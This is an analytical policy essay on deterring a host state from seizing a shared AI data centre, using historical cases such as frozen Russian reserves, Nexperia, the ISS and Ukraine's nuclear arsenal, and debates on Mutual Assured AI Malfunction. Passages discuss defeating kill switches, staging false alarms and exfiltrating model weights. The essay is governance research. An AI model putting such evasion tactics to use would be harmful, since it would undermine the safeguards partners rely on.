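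The holders then struggled to decide what to do with the money. For almost four years the European Union had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so any one member could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze open-ended. A week later its leaders failed to agree on using the assets to back a loan to Ukraine and borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. Belgium feared it would have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the scheme, and Euroclear had about €16 billion of its clients' assets stuck in Russia. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for the equivalent of about $230 billion.

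At the end of 2025 the Russian money was still frozen, and Russia still owned it. Profits from the money were helping to repay a $50 billion G7 loan to Ukraine. The freeze had not ended the war, but it gave the West something to offer in a settlement. The Western assets held in Russia were worth less, but they probably did more to restrain Russia's opponents than the frozen money did to restrain Russia, since Belgium was cautious partly because it feared losing them.

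Partners in a data centre can avoid the first mistake by specifying in their original agreement what the deposit is and when a partner loses access to it. They should also decide in advance whether to confiscate the deposit or freeze it. A host that has seized the building has more reason to return it if it can still get its deposit back.

### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

Foreign companies had property in Russia as well. On the day of the invasion, Russian airlines were leasing about 500 foreign-owned aircraft, worth some $10 billion. EU sanctions gave European leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts. On 10 March Russia banned the export of aircraft, and four days later Putin signed a law that let airlines register the planes in Russia. Owners recovered some planes that were abroad, but Russian airlines kept more than 400.

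Russia ignored its obligation under the Cape Town Convention, a treaty that commits governments to help owners recover aircraft when a lease ends. This is a discouraging precedent for the legal devices in Bostrom's model, because aircraft leasing has some of the best-developed property rules of any international business.

The owners had thought such a loss possible, since they had insured against it. They spent years arguing with insurers about which policy applied. In June 2025 a High Court judge in London ruled that Russia's export ban had caused the loss, so the insurers that covered war risks had to pay. The ruling covered 147 aircraft and 16 engines, and the awards exceeded $4.5 billion. AerCap, the largest lessor, received about $1 billion, though it had sought about $3.5 billion under a different part of its cover. Russia also paid for some planes. In 2023 AerCap collected $645 million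 for 17 aircraft and five engines leased to Aeroflot's group, in a settlement that let the airline fly the planes abroad without fear of their being seized.

The aircraft did not restrain the EU, which imposed sanctions knowing they were in Russia. They belonged to private companies, mostly in Ireland, and their $10 billion value was small compared with the stakes of a European war. Insurance had also spread the loss. Insurance weakens a hostage because the owner has less to lose, so partners should ban insurance that covers a deposit lost through the depositor's own breach.

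In exchange, Russia lost parts and technical support from Boeing and Airbus, which stopped providing them in March 2022. Russian airlines stripped some planes to repair others and bought parts through third countries. Reuters found that at least $1.2 billion worth of parts had reached them between May 2022 and June 2023. Passenger numbers fell from 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but recovered to about 112 million in 2024. Newer engines caused more trouble, and by late 2024 airlines had reportedly parked about half of their 66 newest Airbus single-aisle jets because they could not get the engines serviced.

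Losing servicing hurt Russia, but slowly and unevenly, and Russia never returned the fleet. Aircraft need maintenance far more often than chips do, and people die when an aircraft fails, so a host that had seized a data centre would find it easier to keep running it without servicing.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year, many of them for cars. It makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then sends about 70 per cent of its chips to Dongguan, in China, where workers cut and package them. Nexperia therefore had its headquarters in the Netherlands but depended on a factory in China that it could not quickly replace.

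On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, used a 1952 law to give himself power to block Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian's control. On 4 October China banned the export of Nexperia's finished chips from Dongguan.

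Many of these chips cost a few cents, but carmakers had only weeks of stock. By the end of October Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico, and European manufacturers were warning that they might have to halt production too. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

The Dutch government seems not to have expected the ban, since its announcement said that normal production could continue. China's hold over the Dongguan factory therefore failed to deter the intervention, but it helped to reverse it. Neither the frozen reserves nor the withheld aircraft parts had that effect on Russia. The reversal was incomplete, because the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and left Zhang suspended. By then the two halves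 of the company were barely working together. The Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side was looking for other suppliers.

China's export ban was also part of a wider trade dispute. The day before Karremans acted, the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, such as Wingtech. Washington suspended that rule for a year as part of the deal between Trump and Xi. It is hard to tell how much of the Dutch retreat was due to idle car factories and how much to American diplomacy.

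For deterring the seizure of shared AI hardware, how quickly a loss hurts matters more than its monetary value. A component worth almost nothing gave China more leverage in a month than $300 billion had given the West in years, because carmakers ran out of it quickly and had no substitute ready. The partners in a data centre would want similar leverage over the host, though it need not involve AI. A host that imports most of its medicines or fuel would have more to fear in the first month from losing those imports than from losing new chips. But the partners' citizens would have to tolerate the use of such leverage, and many governments would never carry out a threat to cut off medicines.

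### Two halves of a space station

The International Space Station depends on both Russia and the United States. The Russian section has the engines that raise the station's orbit, which would otherwise sink because of drag from the upper atmosphere. The American section has the gyroscopes that keep the station pointing the right way, and it supplies most of the electricity. If either country withdrew its part, both would soon have trouble keeping the station in orbit.

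On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, asked on social media who would save the International Space Station from an uncontrolled fall if the United States blocked cooperation. Five weeks later an American astronaut, Mark Vande Hei, came home in a Russian capsule as planned. In July 2022 the two agencies agreed to keep carrying each other's crews. That month Russia also said it would leave the project after 2024, but in 2023 it committed to staying until 2028.

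On the International Space Station, Russia and the United States each controlled a function that the other needed every week. Both knew what they would lose if cooperation ended, and neither could stockpile enough to manage alone. This dependence probably helped the partnership survive Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which ended most other cooperation between them. It did not prevent the invasion, because the loss of a space laboratory was trivial by comparison. The temptation to cheat was also small, since half a space station is of little use. A seized data centre can be very useful, so mutual dependence would have to outweigh a much stronger temptation.

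Partners could still copy part of the International Space Station's design by dividing the work so that the site in West trains models while the site in East stores the data and runs the tests, with each day's work at one site needing results from the other. A bloc that broke away would first have to rebuild the missing half, and how long that took would depend on how much it had prepared. The United States has been preparing in space, where an American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in June 2022 and a SpaceX capsule did so in November 2024. A host that begins practising its partners' half of the work may only want a backup in case of accidents, but the partners should ask to practise the host's half too, or they will soon depend on the host more than it depends on them.

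## Could the partners disable or destroy seized hardware?

Sanctions and forfeited deposits leave the host with a working data centre. If the partners can disable or destroy the hardware, the host loses what it seized, so its loss grows with the hardware's value. In the running example, the hardware is worth 100 to the host and the forfeited cooperation 40. The host holds back if it sees more than a 60 per cent chance that the partners will disable the site. The same threshold applies to a sanction costing 100. If the host comes to value the hardware at 400, that sanction fails even if it is certain, because the host gains 400 and loses 140 from the sanction and the forfeited cooperation combined. A threat to disable the site still works, provided the host thinks it more than 90 per cent likely to succeed.

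The partners also have better reasons to carry out this threat than to ban the host's exports. The host has already taken the hardware, and disabling it stops the host from using it against them. But they also give up hope of getting the site back in working order, and that hope may be strong in the first days of a crisis, while diplomats are still promising a deal.

Timing matters more for disabling hardware than for sanctions. An embargo that starts late still hurts, but a shutdown may achieve little once the host has copied the model weights or finished the training run it wanted.

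### Who may press the switch?

If every partner's leader has a kill switch, as in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", pressing it after a seizure is a form of retaliation. The agreement has to specify how many leaders must press their switches together.

Suppose each of eight partners has a 2 per cent chance in any year of pressing wrongly, because of a faulty sensor, a forged message or an unrelated quarrel. If one press is enough to shut down the site, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 15 per cent a year. If two partners must press, it falls to about 1 per cent. Now suppose the host does seize the site, and each partner has a 70 per cent chance of pressing despite the host's threats and offers. The chance that at least two partners press is more than 99 per cent. If the rule requires six, the chance that enough of them press is only 55 per cent, which is too low to deter the host in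 the example.

These figures assume that the partners decide independently, but they wouldn't. One forged video could fool several governments at once, and the host could threaten all eight with the same gas cutoff. Even so, a threshold of two or three looks much better than a threshold of one or six.

A leader who can press the switch alone could also use it for extortion, demanding a larger share of the profits or a concession on fishing rights whenever an important training run was about to start. The host would expect such demands and value the partnership less, which lowers F.

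Stopping the hardware should take fewer partners than the six founders MacAskill would require for reading the model weights, because the partners can reverse a mistaken stop but cannot take back released weights.

### Evidence and false alarms

After a seizure, the partners will know less about the site than before, because the host can cut the cables, detain the inspectors and claim there was a fire. The partners should therefore agree in advance on a few signs that justify a shutdown, such as missed inspection reports, armed men inside the inner gate, or a large computing job that nobody approved. Secret intelligence about the host's intentions is weaker evidence, because each government will interpret it differently and some will not want to reveal how they got it.

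If the switch works by sending a message to the site, the host can defeat it by cutting the connection first. The alternative is hardware that stops unless the partners keep renewing their permission. The partners then don't need the resolve to retaliate, because they only have to stop renewing. The drawback is that an accidental loss of connection, such as a ship's anchor damaging an undersea cable, could also shut down the site.

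A temporary shutdown is expensive but bearable. If the first two Abu Dhabi buildings, which cost $7.6 billion, are useful for four years, each day of wrongful shutdown wastes about $5 million. Ruining the chips by mistake could waste most of the $7.6 billion. The partners could therefore use the rule suggested earlier for the guards, with a low threshold for a pause and a higher one for permanent damage. For example, any two partners could agree to stop the hardware for a week, and any five could then agree to ruin it. On the same assumptions as before, five would agree about 80 per cent of the time. The week-long pause would have to be well short of the breakout time.

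The agreement must also specify who pays for a false alarm. If the partner that triggered the shutdown must pay, it will hesitate in a real crisis. All nine countries could share the cost of an honest mistake, and fine a partner only if it triggered the shutdown when none of the agreed warning signs was present. Before anyone restarts the hardware, inspectors should leave the site and confirm in person that all is well, because a host holding them inside could dictate what they say on the phone.

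The host may also stage false alarms. After three harmless power cuts in a month, the partners would learn to wait before disabling or destroying the hardware, and the host could begin its seizure with a fourth.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Partners without a working switch would have to attack the site from outside. The best-known plan for attacks on AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other country. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A government that expects this sabotage has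 less reason to seek dominance.

The attacks form an escalation ladder. Rivals begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give the project's owner a chance to back down.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit first, but the resemblance is limited. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals attack a project pre-emptively because they fear what it will become. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each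 generation designs the next.

MAIM was proposed for rival national projects, which governments try to hide from each other. Partners in a shared site know its address, floor plan and equipment, because their own engineers helped to install the equipment. A seizure would be a definite event, so the partners could respond without having to judge how close the host was to superintelligence. They would also need to disable only one site, or a few, rather than a whole country's AI industry.

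The partners would, however, have less time than rivals under MAIM, who can escalate step by step over months while a project grows. Partners can't reasonably sabotage a site while the host is sharing it honestly, so they would have to fit every step into the breakout time.

### Watching a rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that rivals will not see each other's progress clearly enough for MAIM to work. Counting chips and data centres, he says, misses advances in algorithms, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may also come faster than spies can report it, and it may be spread over many laboratories. Spying is itself provocative, because an agent who can watch a project can also steal from it.

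Arnold worries that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. He also worries that they might miss a real bid. If each government knows that the other might attack by mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would reduce it. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but the problem remains until the inspections are agreed.

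A shared site has inspectors from the start, so most of Arnold's objection applies only after a seizure. The partners will then know that the host controls the building, but they may not know whether it has broken the technical locks. If they believe breaking the locks will take four months and it actually takes four weeks, they may still be negotiating three months after the locks are broken.

### Whether sabotage would work

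Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that the attacks would succeed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, among them an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and a counterstrike that almost certainly gets through. They find that MAIM lacks four, including the trigger and the known attacker, and they are unsure about the other three, including whether an attack would succeed. A cyberattack might only slow a project down, and the project's owner could rebuild a ruined data centre or move the training elsewhere. A threat that may not work is also less believable, because carrying it out risks war.

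Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Wildeford and Delaney judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that a government that stops a project before it is finished does not need a surviving arsenal, and that fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They add that protecting a project against sabotage would take so much time and effort that its owner would fall behind, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

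The first part of the answer addresses attribution but not rebuilding. The point about supply is stronger, especially for a shared site, because a host whose seized chips had been ruined would need new ones and might have to buy them from the countries whose chips it seized. This would not apply to a host that makes its own chips or has a friendly supplier.

### Where to draw the line

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The middle column below summarises his view of rival national projects, and the right-hand column applies the same conditions to a seized shared site.

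| Condition | Rival national project | Seized shared site |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | Doubtful, because progress comes in small steps | Met for an open seizure, doubtful for a gradual one |
| The other side can monitor the line | Poorly | Well, until the host shuts out the inspectors |
| It can state the line clearly | With difficulty | Easily |
| It is able to carry out the threat | It can probably only delay the project | Likely, if a switch works and the weights are still inside |
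| It is willing to | Uncertain for open attacks | More likely for a switch than for a missile |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful when the prize is dominance | Depends on what the host can keep |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, but both continue more slowly. To threaten more than delay, a government would have to attack targets outside the project. Such attacks are a form of punishment and are more likely to lead to war.

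He also finds the plan circular. Governments are supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack, but the threat isn't credible unless they can detect violations, and for that they need inspections. Partners in shared hardware avoid this problem because they can insist on inspections before they deliver the first chip.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can deter too. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. They also point out that much of the law relies on words such as "reasonable". For shared hardware, the partners gain nothing from a vague line against an open seizure, but it helps against a gradual takeover, because a host that knows exactly which step triggers the shutdown can stop one step short.

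### The risk of a hair trigger

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr think MAIM would make war more likely. As Mazarr recounts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure when to attack, so each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it.

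The number of targets is much less of a problem at a shared site. But the last point still applies in full, because a host that gets a sufficiently capable system running may be able to stop the partners from reaching it.

Another of their objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a country that gives in to the threat and halts its project loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, and that the threat might still steer it towards less dangerous methods.

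A host that leaves the site alone keeps its share of the computing, its income and its deliveries of new chips. If it seizes the site and the partners disable the hardware, it loses all three. Complying is also easier for the host than for a country under MAIM, which has to abandon its best hope of security. The host only has to keep using the hardware on the agreed terms. This holds only while those terms remain attractive, so partners who reduce the host's share also weaken their deterrent.

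Mazarr prefers that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects and protect their own by hiding, dispersing and hardening equipment. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a related case for resilience without trying to slow AI down. But at a shared site, the concrete and air defences that protect the hardware from outsiders would also protect it from the partners after a seizure.

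### Attacks before a seizure

Partners who fear a seizure might act before it happens. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also at RAND, examine in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether the prospect of AGI could lead rival states to start a war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others. They also identify the variables that make such an attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI concluded from their work that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Telling governments what AI might do could therefore increase the risk of war between them.

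The same belief would make the partners more willing to destroy a seized site, which helps deterrence, but also more willing to act on a rumour. A host that expected them to act on a rumour might seize the site early to protect it. A reversible switch reduces this risk, since a nervous partner can call for a week's pause instead of an air strike.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the debate and estimates how likely governments are to go through with any of this. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would launch attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

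The first two figures alone give a 42 per cent chance of effective attacks, well short of the 60 per cent needed in the running example. They are one researcher's guesses about two nuclear powers, and a partnership that has a kill switch and faces a non-nuclear host ought to do better. But the estimates are this low even though Delaney is fairly sympathetic to the logic of MAIM, so partners should not assume that a host will believe the threat of an attack.

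### Putting the chips in known places

MIRI has also drafted a treaty that would gather nearly all AI chips into declared sites under international monitoring. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at one of these sites. The main purpose is to let inspectors see what the chips are doing or confirm that they are switched off. MIRI adds that concentrating the chips would make it easier for the other parties to destroy them if a country persisted in violating the treaty.

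Large sites are hard to hide even if undeclared. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably find clusters as small as about 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Declaring the chips therefore matters most for small clusters, which a country might otherwise use to continue its AI work after losing its large ones.

Concentrating the hardware in one place also helps a host that wants to seize it, because there is more to take. If hardware worth 100 were split equally among five countries, each host could seize only 20, which is less than the 40 it would forfeit in lost cooperation, so the partners wouldn't need force to deter any of them. But five distant sites are harder to use for training one large model, and the partners would have to watch all five.

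### Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres

No government is publicly known to have destroyed a frontier AI site, but Iran has damaged ordinary data centres with drones. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones started hitting Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. They struck two in the UAE directly and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by striking close to it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). More strikes followed.

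The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and in some places the water used to put out fires did further damage. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn 2026). Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that one can take over if another has a fire or a power cut. The strikes took out two of the UAE's three zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, so the backup failed.

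At the end of April, Amazon said repairs would take several more months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In mid-September it said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

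Six and a half months is longer than the four-month breakout time used in the earlier examples, and Amazon was well placed to make repairs, since it plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other projects in 2026 and no supplier was refusing to sell to it. A host under embargo would probably take longer. The strikes also got through in countries with modern air defences.

The case is less informative about escalation, because Iran was already at war and had little to lose by hitting another building. It also doesn't show how many chips a strike would destroy. An outage could be enough for Iran, but partners want to stop the host from using the chips at all, and chips in a building without power may still work if somebody carries them out.

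The disrupted payments show the risk of running civilian services on a shared site. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. If the host's banks and hospitals ran on the shared hardware, disabling it would harm the public, so the partners would be slower to do it. MAIM's supporters favour remote sites for similar reasons. The partners could go further and keep civilian services off the hardware altogether.

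### Copied weights

Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf recovered by restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach. A host could do the same with a stolen AI system. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 100-gigabit connection could send it out of the building in under three minutes, before any missile would arrive. A host that has been stealing data for months may have its copy before the seizure begins.

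How much this matters depends on how much of the site's value is in the weights. Suppose the site is worth 100 to the host and the weights account for 50 of that. If the host copies the weights first, it keeps 50 even if the partners are certain to destroy the site. That is more than the 40 it forfeits by seizing the site, so it still does so. If the weights account for only 30, the threat of destruction can still deter the host, but only if the host thinks destruction is at least 86 per cent likely.

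The partners can make a stolen copy of the weights less useful. Dividing the encryption key, as MacAskill proposes, would make the copy useless until the host broke the encryption. The partners could also keep the most capable model away from the site they trust least, though that would upset the balance between sites that hold each other's hardware hostage. A copy also needs chips to run on, so a host with few chips of its own would lose much of the benefit if it lost the building, while a host with a large domestic AI industry would lose very little.

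### Buried and scattered chips

A host could also put the hardware out of its partners' reach by building underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat for this to be easy. After the Iranian strikes, however, the UAE began to consider underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A host might build underground out of fear of Iranian drones or of its own partners, so the partners could not infer much from the construction. The partners could agree to bury the computing halls and leave the cooling plant and substations on the surface. That would give the chips some protection from a stray drone and leave the partners a way to shut the site down, though an outside enemy could also hit the surface equipment.

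Moving the chips after a seizure would be slow. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. The host would also need a second building with enough power and liquid cooling, and would have to prepare it beforehand, perhaps disguised as a commercial project. The partners could ask for the right to inspect any large data centre in the host's territory, whoever owns it.

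### A nuclear-armed host

Missiles are a poor threat against a country with nuclear weapons. Half the computing in MacAskill's project would be in the United States, and it is hard to imagine Canada or the Netherlands bombing it. Wildeford and Delaney note that even a cyberattack could be dangerous, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with a nuclear strike.

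A kill switch is a more believable threat, because it kills nobody and affects only equipment that the partners partly own. The host might still call it a cyberattack, though that would be harder to argue if the host had signed an agreement describing the switch and the conditions for using it. But a powerful host would have more specialists who could try to defeat the switch, and if they succeeded, the partners would have no safe way to attack the building.

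### The partners' own people

Engineers, inspectors and guards from the partner countries would probably be inside when the host seized the site. The host could keep them there, as the Bosnian Serbs kept peacekeepers at likely bombing targets. A switch would shut down the chips without hurting the staff. Hitting a substation or the cooling plant would be more dangerous for them, and bombing the computing halls would probably kill some of them.

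The partners can lower the risk by housing off-duty staff well away from the site and keeping the cooling plant far from the offices. They could also run more of the work remotely, but fewer of their people would then be on site to notice a gradual takeover. If the switch failed and the host held a hundred of their citizens in the halls, the partners might wait for negotiations to free them, and the host could use that time to work on the locks.

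## What restrained countries that held nuclear weapons without the codes?

Nobody has seized a locked data centre, so nobody knows how hard a host country would try to break the locks or what would make it stop. But several governments have had another country's locked nuclear weapons on their soil. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited thousands of warheads while Moscow kept the launch codes. Greece, Turkey and other American allies have hosted American bombs under American guard. These countries had the weapons, or could have taken them within hours, but could not readily fire them. Their behaviour suggests how much the locks held them back and how much they feared the consequences.

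### Ukraine's inheritance

The fullest account is by the historian Mariana Budjeryn, who worked in Ukrainian, Belarusian, Kazakh and American archives. The arsenal in Ukraine was the third-largest in the world. In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, Budjeryn (2022) counts 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 tactical weapons, which are smaller and meant for use on or near a battlefield.

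Ukrainian soldiers guarded the warheads. Budjeryn's book on the subject had said that the central stores remained under Moscow's control. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, disputed this in an exchange with her in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). She agreed with him, citing a former missile commander's memoir that dates the stores' transfer to 1992. Retired Russian officers had also told Pifer that Ukrainians guarded the warheads, and said they had trusted the guards largely because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces.

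Only Russia's president had the briefcase and code that activated the launch system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had a telephone line for consultations. He wanted a button that would block a launch from Ukraine, but the head of a Ukrainian guidance-systems firm told him that engineers could not add one without Russia's consent. Kravchuk and the general commanding the missiles instead agreed on a spoken code, without which the general would not carry out an order from Moscow. Kravchuk therefore had to rely on the general's loyalty rather than on a technical lock like Russia's.

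### Six to eighteen months

*Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) reports that analysts thought Ukraine could have gained control of the launch system in six to 18 months. Time reported that senior Russian officers expected the codes to last six months to a year, though they had reason to make the danger sound close.

Ukraine was unusually well placed to defeat the locks because a firm in Kharkiv had built command equipment for Soviet missiles, including devices that blocked unauthorised access. This is a reason not to let the host's companies design or manufacture the locks on shared AI hardware.

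The bombers' weapons had the weakest protection. Their crews stored them about a mile from the runways, and the Ukrainian air force apparently had custody of them. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, called the coded locks on the cruise missiles "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

Even with control of the missiles, Ukraine would have struggled to use and maintain its arsenal. The 46 newer missiles could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, so European Russia was too close to target. The 130 older ones could have reached Moscow, but they ran on toxic, corrosive fuel and were due to wear out in 1998. The warheads would expire within five to ten years, and Ukraine had no plant to enrich uranium or make replacements. In mid-1993 its space agency estimated that a guidance system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected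 reprocessing the old warheads' material to cost another $400–500 million a year.

### Threats and offers

In 1993 the foreign ministry told Ukraine's leaders that keeping the weapons would bring isolation and sanctions. Officials also feared for the country's nuclear power stations, which supplied about 30 per cent of its energy and ran on Russian fuel. Ukraine also relied on Russia for emergency maintenance of the warheads, which had to take place at the manufacturer's site, according to Russia in Global Affairs. Kravchuk worried that neglected missiles could become "more dangerous than Chernobyl".

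In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament agreed to give up only 36 per cent of the missiles and 42 per cent of the warheads, and made the rest conditional on compensation and security guarantees. Two months later the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Russia would take the warheads and send back power-station fuel worth as much as the uranium in them. The United States would pay to dismantle the missiles and bombers. Ukraine and Russia were to make the exchange in instalments, so neither had to trust the other with everything at once. In the first ten months Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads and Russia 100 tonnes of fuel.

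In December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia also signed the Budapest Memorandum, which promised to respect Ukraine's borders but specified no penalty for breaking that promise. The last warheads left in 1996, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A host may therefore hesitate to give up a technical advantage for a promise, and partners who want it to accept locks will probably have to offer a firmer guarantee than the memorandum did.

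### Why did Ukraine give up the weapons?

Cost is the simplest explanation, because $3 billion was a lot for Ukraine during a severe economic crisis. But Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that India, Pakistan and North Korea started with less and still built bombs. They also find the evidence for a technical barrier "mixed and inconclusive".

There is better evidence that fear of isolation restrained Ukraine. This fear appears in the foreign ministry's own papers, and Ukraine badly needed loans from the International Monetary Fund. The cooperation Ukraine stood to lose, F in the earlier terms, was very large. Security assurances probably affected the timing more than the decision. Parliament demanded guarantees, received much weaker assurances, and still voted to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

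Budjeryn gives more weight than most to identity and norms. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, many Ukrainians associated nuclear technology with Soviet rule. Pro-independence politicians also saw that missiles controlled from Moscow would tie Ukraine to Russia. Some members of parliament wanted Ukraine to be a "temporary" nuclear state, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no such category.

Sinovets and Budjeryn write that Ukrainian leaders hardly thought about deterrence. The only politician who openly argued for a nuclear deterrent was Volodymyr Tolubko, a former missile commander, and he seemed more worried about the United States than about Russia. Their account may understate parliament's interest in a deterrent. When a private group gave members an American scholar's case for a Ukrainian bomb together with a rebuttal, they asked for 70 more copies of the case and none of the rebuttal.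 Pifer thinks the outcome might have been quite different if Kyiv had seriously expected a Russian invasion.

Kazakhstan and Belarus also had missiles under Moscow's control, so the locks can't explain why only Ukraine bargained for two years. Belarus hardly hesitated to give up its missiles. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbaev, spent the spring of 1992 calling his country a temporary nuclear state, then agreed in May to give up the weapons. By then he had signed a defence treaty with Russia, and he was in Washington partly to agree an oil investment that Chevron expected to reach $50 billion over 40 years. Ukraine had no such treaty with Russia and was quarrelling with it over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet.

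If Ukraine had faced the locks but no threat of isolation and no offers, it would probably have kept the missiles for longer, and a government that wanted to use them could have broken the locks for less than the cost of a new weapons programme. If it had faced the same threats and offers but the missiles had no locks, most of its leaders would still have had little wish to use them, but Moscow and Washington would have been far less patient. The negotiators took just over two years to reach the January 1994 deal, which is longer than the longest estimate of the breakout time, so for at least the last six months they also relied on Ukraine not having tried very hard to break the locks.

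### Tactical weapons with doubtful locks

Moscow was much less patient about the tactical weapons. A Russian general who later ran the directorate in charge of nuclear weapons wrote that Russia did not finish fitting coded locks until 1993, so some of the tactical weapons in Ukraine may have had no locks. Pifer and colleagues disagree about how many did. Polina Sinovets suggests that the Russians could not be sure, which would explain their hurry.

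In February 1992 Kravchuk halted the shipments to Russia. Russian officials warned that weapons still in Ukraine "may be destroyed at their current locations". Shipments resumed in April, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling, and finished within weeks. The removal was also easier because many officers, according to RFE/RL, were still obeying commanders linked to Moscow.

Russia removed the tactical weapons within about five months of the Soviet collapse, but the last long-range warheads stayed in Ukraine for more than four years. Tactical weapons are easier to move, and Soviet forces had begun withdrawing them earlier, so the locks were not the only reason for the difference. Still, Moscow seems to have been unwilling to rely on threats alone for weapons whose locks it doubted.

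### American weapons on allied bases

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Europe, although American law required Americans to keep custody of them. Late that year members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited 15 weapons sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. They came to regard American custody as "fictional". Harold Agnew, a physicist who travelled with them, later described four fighter-bombers on a German runway, loaded with nuclear bombs and guarded by one young American private with a rifle and eight rounds of ammunition.

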